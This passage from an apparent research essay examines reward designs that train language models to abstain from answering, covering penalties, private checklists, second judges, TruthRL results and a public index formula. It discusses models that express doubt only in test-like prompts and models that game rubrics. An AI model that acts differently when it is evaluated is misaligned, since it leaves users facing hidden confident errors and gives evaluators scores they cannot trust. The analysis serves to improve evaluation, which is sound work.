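Some models may express doubt only when the instructions resemble a test. An instruction to guess almost stopped GPT-5-mini from abstaining on SimpleQA. Training with many stated penalties should teach a model to adapt to the penalty instead of learning one fixed threshold. The proof by Tan and colleagues suggests that almost any mix of penalties avoids this problem, but they built the mix into the reward and didn't state a penalty in the prompt. Developers should also train and test with some prompts that have no mention of scoring. A model can learn to hedge by default, as the fine-tuned OLMo models did.

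### Private checklists and second judges

Keeping the gold checklist private prevents a developer from training on its answers. A model can still learn the style of the questions, and the protection weakens each time the developer uses the results to choose between versions. Suppose 50 versions of a model all have a true confident-wrong rate of 20%. On 200 questions, the measured rate has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the lowest of the 50 measured rates could be about 14%. The effect will be smaller if the versions answer the same questions and make similar mistakes, but the developer should still test the chosen version on new questions.

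Changing the checklist during training can make it harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes one such method, Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random set of criteria at each step. RubricArmor itself repairs faulty criteria before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, then evaluates the model on separate questions with three stronger judges.

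A second judge that plays no part in training is a useful check on any of these methods. When Wei and colleagues had three models grade TruthRL's answers on CRAG, the share of wrong answers was 18.2% to 20.2%, depending on the judge, compared with 42.9% to 45.3% before training. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come from one judge's quirks. But judges can share biases, and a second judge with the same checklist won't measure what the checklist omits. The evaluator should also have a judge compare answers without the checklist and have people check a sample.

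### Whether an imperfect penalty is better than none

Rewarding accuracy alone is imperfect too, because models already raise their scores by guessing. Despite these failures, the TruthRL results support replacing it. Averaged over four question sets, the three-outcome reward produced 6 to 10 fewer right answers per 100 questions than the binary reward, depending on the model and on whether it had web pages. It also produced 29 to 58 fewer wrong answers. The trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 0.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which is probably true for most factual questions.

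The reply doesn't apply to every penalty. A reward that makes "Unknown" the best response to half of the questions, or a grader that rejects most right answers, can produce a model that is worse than one that guesses. These failures are at least easy to see, because accuracy drops sharply.

It is more worrying if the model expresses doubt only in tests. The measured confident-wrong rate would fall, but users would see as many confident errors as before and might trust the model more because of its good score. This is a reason to test the model with ordinary prompts after training. It does not justify going back to rewarding guesses, which makes confident errors more likely both in tests and in ordinary use.

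### A public index as a target

Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index already gives developers a public target for both accuracy and non-hallucination, with up to 10 points for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and up to 5 for a low hallucination rate. Developers can optimise for this formula by training on it or, less strongly, by releasing whichever version scores best.

Applying the formula to the Llama results on CRAG shows what it would favour:

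| Training | Right | Wrong | Points out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 5.6 |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 6.1 |
| Three-outcome reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 8.4 |
| Three-outcome reward, abstention worth 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 8.5 |
| Three-outcome reward, rule-based grader | 0% | 3.6% | 4.8 |

The formula gives clearly higher scores to the models that learned to abstain than to the one that always guesses, which is an improvement on ranking by accuracy. But it gives the useless model in the last row almost as many points as the untrained model, which gets nearly half of the questions right.

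The confidence a model needs before answering also changes with its own results. If a model gets 30% of the questions right and 35% wrong, and abstains on the rest, one more answer raises its expected score only if the chance of being right is above about 53%. For a model with 50% right and 25% wrong, the threshold is about 67%. Training on this formula would therefore teach a rule about when to answer that shifts as the model improves and is unrelated to how much harm a wrong answer does.
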